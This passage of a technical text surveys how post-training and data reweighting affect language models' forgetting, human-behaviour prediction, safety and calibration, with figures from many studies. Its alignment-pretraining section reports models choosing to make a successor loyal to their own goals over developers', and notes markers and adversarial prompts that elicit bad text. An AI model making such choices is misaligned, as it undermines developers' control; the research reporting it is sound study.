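After their experiment with digits and clothing, described earlier, Shenfeld and colleagues also studied forgetting in language models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, by supervised training or by reinforcement learning, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods produced equal skill at the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while supervised training caused substantial forgetting. The reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

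The digit experiment suggests why. The network had to classify a digit as even or odd, and naming any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose the network already classifies a picture of a 4 as "4". Reinforcement learning samples answers from the network and rewards the correct ones, so this answer doesn't need to change. In supervised training, every even digit might be labeled "0". That is equally correct for this task, but learning it means overwriting much of what the network had learned.

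To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence from the starting network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised training on the output of a network trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the target is from the starting model. Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby target, and having a model rewrite its safety examples in its own words probably helps for the same reason.

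The rule is looser for language models, where the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for the digits. None of the tasks involved safety. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of safety methods, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered average scores by 1.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the size of the model, and supervised training on STAR-1 lowered them by 2.5 to 4.7. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a small drop, since Alpha-Align also uses it and lowered scores by 2.0 to 9.0 points.

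### The cost to anyone who needs a predictor

Some users need the estimate of human behaviour that a model loses in post-training. Social scientists use language models to stand in for survey respondents, and developers use them to simulate customers when testing a chatbot. A changed objective makes the model less useful to them even if every exam score stays the same.

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained on human feedback. The trained versions had higher perplexity on all nine kinds of text, from scientific papers to conversations with assistants. The result for conversations is surprising, because they resemble the text that the training was meant to produce. The gap remained even after the researchers trained each model further on the kind of text they were testing. An unfamiliar format is therefore unlikely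 to be the whole explanation, and some of the ability to predict text may really be lost, though Li and colleagues say only that it isn't trivial to recover.

They suggest that the model gets worse at predicting other text because it keeps to familiar wording, which helps it anticipate the rest of a long reply and so keep the reply coherent. They drew 100 replies to each of 80 prompts from a model trained on human feedback. For each prompt, the most common run of ten words appeared in an average of 60 of the 100 replies.

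Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers even when the reward describes people's preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, and the starting model suggests each half the time. In the usual reward model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to the other, here $\ln(7/3)$. Training with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$ gives odds of $(7/3)^{1/\beta} = (7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, in favour of tea. As a forecast of which drink people prefer, these odds have an excess loss of 1.93 nats per person, even though an assistant that always suggests tea harms nobody.

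*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how much less varied one model's answers were after instruction tuning. The researchers drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped those with similar wording. Qwen3-14B's base model gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers per question, and the instruction-tuned version gave 3.6. Because the grouping compared pairs of adjacent words, it could count two phrasings of one idea as distinct, so the base model's answers probably varied less in opinion than 9.3 suggests.

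Instruction tuning can make a model worse at simulating customers. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, had models play a person planning a trip, with a private list of wishes. When the travel assistant opened by asking how the person was, the human participant and the base model said they were fine. The instruction-tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating and precautions against COVID. Instruction-tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Instruction-tuned models also assigned much higher perplexity to people's messages than to their own, while base models assigned nearly equal perplexity to both.

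The largest comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), assembled 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured each model's log-loss on the participants' choices. Base models had lower log-loss than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. The post-trained models' top choices were also less accurate, which overconfidence alone can't explain because it would leave those choices unchanged.

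Post-training makes models worse at predicting some kinds of human choices and better at predicting others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining. The base model's predictions correlated better with the decisions in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. When both models received the same prompt format, the base model still did better about five times as often as the post-trained one. In single-round games, however, the post-trained model did better about four times as often as the base model, and post-trained models also did better on choices between lotteries.

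Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to act. This works fairly well for simple decisions, but less well over several rounds, when people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. *SimBench* (2025) similarly found that instruction tuning made simulations of people more accurate on questions where most people agreed, but less accurate where opinion was split. A post-trained model may therefore be better at predicting a consensus, and a base model at predicting the range of views.

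Reading times give weaker evidence. People tend to read unpredictable words more slowly, so linguists use a model's loss on each word to predict how long readers will spend on it. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models predicted reading behaviour worse than base models with the same perplexity. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023), instruction tuning improved predictions of reading behaviour for half of the models tested and left them unchanged or worse for the rest.

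This comparison needs models of equal perplexity, because a lower log-loss doesn't mean a better fit to human reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 13 base models from two families and found that the larger ones, which had lower perplexity, predicted reading times worse. They attribute this to memorisation, because a large model assigns high probability to names that slow human readers down.

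Further training can also improve a model's predictions of people, if that is its goal. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model given further training on people's responses in psychology experiments. It predicted responses in experiments it had not been trained on 0.28 standard deviations better than it did before the further training. Users who need both realism and good behaviour can combine two models. Kang and colleagues propose a "tandem" arrangement, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned model picks one without editing it. The resulting messages were almost as varied as the base model's own, and the instruction-tuned model can reject any that are harmful or off topic.

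## Giving rare data more weight

Upweighting rare data changes the distribution the model is trained to match, so a model that learned the weighted data perfectly would have a higher log-loss on the original text. This unavoidable rise is very small, and a noticeable rise usually has another cause.

### The weighted optimum

Suppose that a document $x$ has frequency $p(x)$ and that the training program multiplies its loss by a weight $w(x)$. Training then minimises

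$$-\sum_x w(x)\,p(x)\ln q(x) = Z\left[-\sum_x p_w(x)\ln q(x)\right], \qquad p_w(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average weight, $\sum_x w(x)\,p(x)$. The bracket is ordinary log-loss on the distribution $p_w$, and $Z$ doesn't depend on the model. The optimum is therefore $q = p_w$, the data distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to 1. Showing the model each document $w(x)$ times leads to the same optimum. On the original distribution, this model has an excess loss (a KL divergence, as before) of

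$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_w) = \ln Z - \sum_x p(x)\ln w(x).$$

Take a type of document with a frequency of 1% and a weight of 10, and give everything else a weight of 1. The average weight is $0.99 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.09$, so the model expects this type $0.10/1.09$, or 9.2%, of the time. Its excess loss is

$$\ln 1.09 - 0.01\ln 10 = 0.086 - 0.023 = 0.063 \text{ nats}.$$

This is the excess per choice of document type, and that choice occurs once per document. If documents are 1,000 tokens long, the running example's loss goes from 2.00 to 2.00006 nats per token. Even extreme weights add little:

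| Weight | How often the model expects the type | Excess loss per document (nats) | Excess loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.003 | 0.000003 |
| 10 | 9.2% | 0.063 | 0.00006 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 2.33 | 0.0023 |

A rise of 0.03 nats per token would take a weight of about $10^{15}$.

### Expected frequency and prediction in context

Adding up $p_w$ over all documents with a given beginning gives the ideal weighted model's prediction for each token:

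$$q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\frac{W(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{W(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

Here $W$ is the average weight of the documents that begin with those tokens. If all the documents that begin with the text so far have the same weight, the fraction is 1 and the prediction is the same as without weighting. The weights change a prediction only where the next token is evidence about the type of document.

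Suppose the upweighted type is stories about AI systems. Before any text appears, the weighted model gives such a story a probability of 9.2%, when the true figure is 1%. If the title is 99 times as common in these stories as elsewhere, the probability rises to 91% in the weighted model and 50% in the unweighted one. If the first sentence raises the odds by another factor of 99, the probabilities become 99.9% and 99%. From there on, the two models predict almost the same words. Their predictions are also almost the same for the rest of a physics paper once it is clearly a physics paper.

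A rise that persists through whole documents therefore needs another explanation. A small model has limited capacity, so it may get better at the upweighted text by getting worse at the rest. It may also overfit, memorising the upweighted documents without getting better at new ones of the same type.

Weights on individual tokens change the ideal prediction at every position. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) notes that perplexity by definition gives every token a weight of 1, so an ideal model trained with other weights must score worse on it, though real models can still improve. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gave more weight to words that are distinctive of a document, to reduce memorisation. Ordinary perplexity rose in only one of six configurations, from 17.23 to 18.36 for Pythia 1.4B, which is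 a rise of 0.06 nats in log-loss. For GPT-J, log-loss fell by 0.07 nats. The training data included passages from the same source as the test text, so these figures may not carry over to other text.

### Repeated documents

A developer who wants to train a model on more rare data often has to repeat the few examples available. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small repeated portion. Repeating that portion a few times or very many times did little harm, but a middling number of repetitions did surprisingly large damage. The damage was greatest at about the point where the model had memorised the repeated text. It disproportionately affected the ability to copy from earlier in a passage, which models use to learn from examples in a prompt. The loss on Python code, which was unlike the training text, also rose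 slightly.

Giving 1% of the corpus a weight of 10 would make repeated documents 9.2% of the training data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studied a similar share, 10%, using the repeats to represent duplicates that imperfect cleaning leaves in a corpus. Damage from repetition is a real loss of capability, and the formula for the weighted optimum does not include it.

### Weights that fade

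Weights can also have little lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, with weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog" early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the photos. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test photo, about the same as the 78% agreement between networks that differed only in their random seeds.

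A photo of a cat should be labelled a cat however much weight cats get, so the ideal predictions don't depend on the weights. Weights matter when a network has to accept more errors on one class to make fewer on another, and a network that fits every training photo doesn't face that choice. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this mathematically. Byrd and Lipton partly restored the effect of weighting by penalising large parameters, which stops a network from becoming ever more confident. Removing some photos of one animal also had a lasting effect, even though weighting the loss did not.

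Pretraining is less likely to have this problem, because the same opening can lead to many different continuations and the model is usually trained on most of its data only once or a few times. Fine-tuning on a small dataset over many passes is closer to the cats and dogs example. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers typically stop after three or four.

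### Training for the worst group

A developer can adjust the weights during training, rather than fix them in advance, by repeatedly moving weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks this way, minimising $\max_g L_g$, where $L_g$ is the loss on group $g$. One task was to classify people in photos as blond or dark-haired. Blond men, the smallest group, appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos, or 0.9%.

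| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty on large parameters | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Worst-group training did not help here under standard settings, because the network already fitted nearly every training photo in every group. With a strong penalty, it raised accuracy on the worst group by 49 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the model that worked better for people in that group.

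*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) applied a similar method to topics in text. Its models had lower perplexity than ordinary ones when the test and training text came from different distributions, which is the situation worst-group training is designed for.

### Lower loss with less weight

Changing the weights can even lower the loss on text that receives less weight. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, describe a method for choosing how much of each domain to include in a corpus:

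1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, continually moving weight to the domains where it lags furthest behind the reference model.
3. Average those weights over the whole run, sample a new training set in those proportions, and train the large model on it.

"DoReMi: Optimizing Data Mixtures Speeds Up Language Model Pretraining" used models with 280 million parameters to choose the training mixture for a model with 8 billion. The data came from the Pile, a corpus with 22 domains. The share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. After the same amount of training, the model trained on the new mixture had a lower loss on all 22 domains, including arXiv, than a baseline trained on the original mixture. The average loss over domains fell from 1.64 to 1.40, and accuracy on five question-answering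 and reading tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points.

This doesn't contradict the weighted optimum, because neither model was near its optimum. Making arXiv papers 29 times rarer in training lowers the probability the model gives to a document being one, which raises the loss by at most $\ln 29$, or 3.4 nats, per paper. Over 1,000 tokens that is 0.003 nats per token, far less than the average improvement of 0.24. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples, and that very unpredictable text also needs few because an untrained model's nearly uniform predictions already suit it. Training on the text in between may then improve the model's predictions on all kinds of text.

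It also matters whether a developer applies the weights by resampling the data or by reweighting the loss. When Xie and colleagues gave both the small and large models a billion parameters, the model trained on the resampled corpus beat the baseline on 19 of the 22 domains. The model trained with a reweighted loss was worse than the baseline on all 22, with an average loss of 2.02 against 1.87. They suspect that reweighting the loss caused the difference. But *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) kept the sampling fixed and changed only the loss weights on knowledge and mathematics text, which raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K by 12 points.

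Later results for DoReMi are mixed. *Aioli* (2024) found that DoReMi did worse than sampling all domains equally in three of six settings, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity, or 0.15 nats. In *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), one set of DoReMi weights did no better than the Pile's default weights when applied to a different model. However, *DataFlex* (2026) found that DoReMi lowered the loss from 3.409 to 3.358 nats with a 3-billion-parameter model on another corpus. Reweighting can therefore lower the loss everywhere, but not reliably.

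### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave the way their training text says AI systems do. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. For another they added documents in which it acts badly, and for a third they removed most discussion of AI.

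They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered some of the scenarios but not others:

| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
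|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit persisted after both models received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

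Adding a small amount of data can have a large effect if the data is concentrated in one kind of context. Suppose that 0.01% of natural documents describe an AI system choosing between good and bad behaviour, and that it behaves badly in half of them. If the developer adds synthetic documents about good behaviour equal to 1% of the corpus, the AI system behaves badly in only about 0.5% of all documents describing such a choice. The text before the choice doesn't distinguish natural documents from synthetic ones, so the model learns to give bad behaviour a probability of about 0.5% in both. In natural documents where the AI system behaves badly, the loss at that point rises by 4.6 nats. Averaged over all natural documents, the excess loss from these choices is only about 0.0002 nats per document.

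The model with the added documents averaged 45% on seven capability benchmarks after post-training, down from 49%. Its accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%. The change in expected frequency can't explain these drops, because setting aside 1% of the probability for new documents adds only 0.01 nats to the loss on each ordinary document. Tice and colleagues point out that the makers of the main corpus had tuned it on several of these benchmarks, so any addition might lower the scores. They also changed the order of the data, and they lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other seeds. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining lowered the average by about 2 points instead of 4 and kept most of the benefit.

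*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such effects can be fragile. The researchers trained models on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules even when it costs money. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model could still describe the charter and said it preferred following rules.

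The effect of the added documents also generalised only partly. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning, and the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. These results fit the idea that added documents mainly change what a model predicts when the context leaves the answer open, so a small amount of clear evidence can override their effect.

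### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful web pages instead of just removing them. A language model turned a page about postcards of lynchings, for example, into a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations, gave them safety training, fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

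| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest documents and rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Training only on the safest documents made the model less safe, which supports the earlier suggestion that models need to train on some harmful text to handle it well.

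Maini and colleagues also inserted warning tags at random positions in harmful passages, so that the tags made up 5% of the passages' length. As the model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This lowered the success rate to about 8%, versus about 30% when the tag was added only during fine-tuning.

Tags can raise log-loss without changing what the model knows. If a model expects the tag at about 5% of positions in harmful text, and the test text contains no tags, its loss on that text rises by about 0.05 nats per token. A researcher can remove this artefact by setting the tag's probability to zero and rescaling the other probabilities before measuring the loss.

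### Marking text as good or bad

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea further by marking every sentence. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and a marker placed before it recorded whether it was good or bad. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, using ordinary log-loss on the marked text, and supplied the good marker when generating text. On the toxicity task, the method lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

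A marked model can keep predicting both kinds of text because the markers divide the original distribution without discarding any of it. If $c$ is the text so far and $x$ the next sentence, then

$$p(x \mid c) = p(\text{good} \mid c)\,p(x \mid \text{good}, c) + p(\text{bad} \mid c)\,p(x \mid \text{bad}, c).$$

An ideal model learns all four terms on the right, so adding them up recovers the original prediction. Suppose 10% of sentences are bad, and a certain insult makes up 20% of the bad ones and 0.01% of the good ones. The insult's overall probability is about 2%, a loss of 3.9 nats. After the good marker, its probability is 0.01%, a loss of 9.2 nats. Both losses come from the same model, so researchers should report which markers they used when measuring the loss.

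The study also tested a weighting method that multiplied each sentence's loss by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the sentence's score. By the formula for the weighted optimum, this leads to the same kind of tilted distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The method improved behaviour only slightly and significantly reduced capability. Filtering improved behaviour much more, but on two of the three tasks it reduced capability more than any other method. Marking offered the best overall trade-off between behaviour and capability. Models trained with it roughly matched ordinary models on language-understanding tasks but did worse at writing code.

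Korbak and colleagues measured general capability partly by KL divergence from GPT-3, which they warn favours models trained, like GPT-3, only to imitate text. Marking also has a security weakness, since anyone who can supply the bad marker can ask for bad text. Even with the good marker, adversarial prompts became steadily more effective over ten rounds of attacks.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections on right and wrong into about 10% of documents and put a marker before each reflection. It trained the model on the reflections but left the markers out of the loss, so an ideal model would not learn to expect a reflection in the middle of an ordinary page, and its loss on unmarked text wouldn't rise. In models with 3 billion parameters, the method improved choices in moral dilemmas and resistance to attacks while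 generally preserving capabilities.

Performance on the dilemmas improved only when the reflections were included from the start of pretraining, whereas Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from late additions. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that introducing interventions in the middle of training worked best for ordinary text generation. The weighted optimum doesn't depend on the order of the data, so these differences must come from how real models learn.

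### Which distribution to test on

A developer should judge a reweighted model mainly by its log-loss on the distribution it is meant to serve. Suppose that Swahili makes up 1% of a company's corpus but 10% of what its users will write. A weight of 11 on Swahili documents makes the two shares match. Here are invented losses, in nats per token, for models trained without and with that weight:

| Test text | Without the weight | With the weight |
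|---|---|---|
| Other languages | 2.000 | 2.004 |
| Swahili | 2.400 | 2.200 |
| Original mixture (1% Swahili) | 2.004 | 2.006 |
| Users' mixture (10% Swahili) | 2.040 | 2.024 |

The weighted model's log-loss is 0.002 nats higher on the original mixture and 0.016 nats lower on the users' mixture. It is the better model for this company, although its slightly higher loss on other languages makes it worse for the people who use them.

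When the aim is good behaviour, the right test text is harder to define. It would pair likely user requests with the responses the developer wants, and would give little weight to stories about treacherous AI systems. The developer should fix this mixture before training, because almost any model can be made to look good if the mixture is chosen afterwards. The developer should also report the loss on the original distribution, so that outsiders can compare the model with others and see which text it now predicts worse.

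## Calibration and its repair

Log-loss can rise because a model's probabilities have become too extreme or too flat, even if the model still ranks possible tokens as well as before. Training on human feedback often makes the probabilities too extreme. Developers can repair this in several ways, some of which lower log-loss and some of which raise it. We have to split log-loss into two parts to distinguish misplaced confidence from lost knowledge.

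### Calibration and refinement

A model is well calibrated, as explained earlier, if its probabilities match observed frequencies. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, describe the standard calculation. A researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. ECE is the weighted average of these gaps:

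$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $m$. A model that is 95% confident every time and right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.25.

Log-loss contains a calibration error of its own. Take all the cases in which a model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, and let $c$ be the share of them in which the answer turns out to be yes. The average loss on these cases is

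$$-c\ln q-(1-c)\ln(1-q)=\underbrace{c\ln\frac{c}{q}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-q}}_{\text{calibration}}\;\underbrace{-\,c\ln c-(1-c)\ln(1-c)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The model's log-loss, averaged over all its predictions, splits in the same way into a calibration error and a refinement error. The calibration error is a KL divergence and is zero when $q=c$. The refinement error is small when the model separates the cases that turn out "yes" from those that turn out "no", whatever probabilities it assigns them.

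Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that a model's refinement error is the lowest loss that can be reached by relabelling its predictions. Relabelling means replacing each predicted probability with a better one without using any more information about the cases. The calibration error is the loss that the best relabelling removes. Refinement error can exceed the entropy of the data because it also includes the loss from giving the same prediction to cases whose true probabilities differ.

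Here are three sets of forecasts for events that happen 70% of the time overall. Half of the events have a true rate of 0.9 and the other half a true rate of 0.5:

| Forecasts | ECE | Log-loss | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every event | 0.25 | 0.935 | 0.324 | 0.611 |
| 0.7 for every event | 0 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 for one half and 0.5 for the other | 0 | 0.509 | 0 | 0.509 |

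If events forecast at 0.95 happen 70% of the time, changing every 0.95 to 0.7 removes the calibration error and lowers the loss by 0.324 nats. Merging equal numbers of calibrated 0.9 and 0.5 forecasts into 0.7 raises the loss by 0.102 nats, although calibration stays perfect. The merged forecasts no longer show which events are more likely, and relabelling them cannot recover that information.

ECE doesn't measure refinement, and it weights errors differently from log-loss. If an event happens half the time and a model gives it a probability of 0.51, the ECE is 0.01 and the excess loss is 0.0002 nats. If an event happens 99% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.999999, the ECE is again 0.01, but the excess loss is 0.082 nats, about 400 times as much.

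During training, a network's calibration can worsen while its refinement, meaning its ability to tell cases apart, improves. Berta and colleagues tracked both in a network learning to classify photos. Refinement was still improving when growing overconfidence began to push the total log-loss up. Training for longer and then repairing the calibration gave a lower final loss than stopping when the loss was lowest.

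### One temperature for every prediction

The most common repair is temperature scaling, which applies one temperature, $T$, to every prediction. It turns the model's original probabilities $p_i$ into

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out examples. With two outcomes, $T$ divides the log-odds. A forecast of 0.95 has log-odds of $\ln 19$, or 2.94, and a true rate of 0.7 has log-odds of $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85. A temperature of about 3.5 therefore turns every 0.95 into 0.7 and recovers the full 0.324 nats. The model gives the same answer as before because 0.7 is above one half.

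Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, which makes the best temperature easy to find. The loss has a single minimum if the model's top choice is wrong at least once. At that minimum, the model's actual loss equals the loss it would have if outcomes followed its own probabilities. With forecasts of 0.95, that hypothetical loss is 0.199 nats and the actual loss is 0.935 nats, which indicates overconfidence. At the best temperature, both are 0.611 nats. The statistician David Cox used the same adjustment in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

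Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence but doesn't make its classifications more accurate. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found them all overconfident. Fitting a single temperature cut expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change the rates of false alarms and missed violations, or the ranking that would be used to choose items for human review.

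### Repairs that raise log-loss

A temperature fitted on a sample can't raise the log-loss on that sample, because the developer could always have left it at 1. It should also lower the loss on new text of the same kind, since fitting one number rarely overfits, but it can raise the loss on a different kind of text.

Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, fitted a temperature for the base model Qwen3-14B on each of nine collections of text. The average was 0.92 for Python code, 1.01 for poetry, 1.06 for Wikipedia and 1.10 for both jokes and news. All are close to 1, as one would expect from a base model trained to match human text, but the differences still matter. Near the best temperature, the rise in loss is roughly

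$$\tfrac12\,v\,\bigl(\Delta(1/T)\bigr)^2,$$

where $v$ is the variance of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model, averaged over positions. If $v$ is 2 (an invented figure), using the temperature for jokes on Python code raises the loss on the code by about 0.03 nats, as much as Intervention B did.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in models trained on human preferences. A version of Llama 3.1 had an expected calibration error of 0.178 on exam questions. A temperature fitted on similar questions lowered this to 0.022, while one fitted on general instructions raised it to 0.251. Fitting on general instructions also worsened calibration in Vicuna-7B, but improved it in two other models.

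Coarse binning raises log-loss by discarding distinctions between predictions, as in the merged forecasts. A system that reduces its scores to "low", "medium" and "high" can have an ECE of zero and still have a higher log-loss than the original scores.

Some developers instead discourage extreme probabilities during training. Label smoothing, for example, sets the target for the correct token at 0.9 rather than 1 and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. An ideal model trained this way gives almost every ordinary token about 90% of its true probability. That adds $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats, to the loss at nearly every position and raises the loss in the running example from 2.00 to about 2.1.

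These methods can also reduce accuracy substantially. When Jin and colleagues applied label smoothing while training on exam questions, average accuracy on five other benchmarks fell by 13.6 to 15.5 points in all four models. In another test, a penalty on confident predictions lowered Mistral-7B's exam accuracy from 59.8% to 44.2%. A method that alternated between improving answers and flattening probabilities cut the same model's ECE from 0.335 to 0.092, but accuracy fell to 25.8%, about the same as guessing.

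Lowering the temperature raises log-loss too, and developers do it to correct a different fault. A base model's text tends to become more random as it gets longer, because each odd token makes the context stranger for the next. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this drift in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Temperatures of 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the randomness but raised log-loss on human text. Instruction tuning did the same, and the largest instruction-tuned models became less random than human text. Cao and colleagues prove that the drift can in theory be corrected without raising log-loss, but their procedure is impractical.

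A repair can also raise log-loss because it fits the model's confidence to correct answers rather than to the text on which the loss is measured. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes the usual method of calibrating a model's answers as fitting the temperature on questions with known correct answers. Suppose a model is right on 95% of a certain kind of question, but web pages give the model's answer only 70% of the time. A confidence of 0.95 is then correct, but its log-loss on the web pages is 0.935. Lowering the confidence to 0.7 would cut that loss to 0.611 but make the model underconfident in its answers.

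### Calibration after human feedback

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that adjusting a single temperature largely repaired the calibration of a model trained with human feedback. In 2023, OpenAI observed that post-training had made GPT-4 poorly calibrated.

Zhu and colleagues investigated which stage of training harms calibration, measuring ECE on next-token prediction, factual text and exam questions. Instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of LLaMA-7B, and reinforcement learning from human feedback added little further harm. Synthetic instructions did more damage than varied ones written by volunteers. The researchers also followed a Pythia model through pretraining. Its ECE on ordinary text levelled off early while its accuracy kept rising, so good calibration is weak evidence that a model knows much.

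Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace the overconfidence to the preference collapse described earlier. A model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one reply does the same with exam options, whether or not its choice is right. They trained four such models further on 3,000 exam questions with answers. A second version of the method also trained the models to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. These are the results for two of the models on new questions from the same exams:

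| Version | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Llama 3.1: ECE | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After preference training | 62.3% | 0.195 | 63.3% | 0.201 |
| With a fitted temperature | 62.3% | 0.113 | 63.3% | 0.080 |
| Further training on answers | 64.1% | 0.024 | 65.1% | 0.065 |
| Further training on questions and answers, with a penalty | 83.4% | 0.090 | 83.0% | 0.098 |

Xiao and colleagues also tried training on the calibration penalty alone. This version had the best calibration, with ECE close to zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options.

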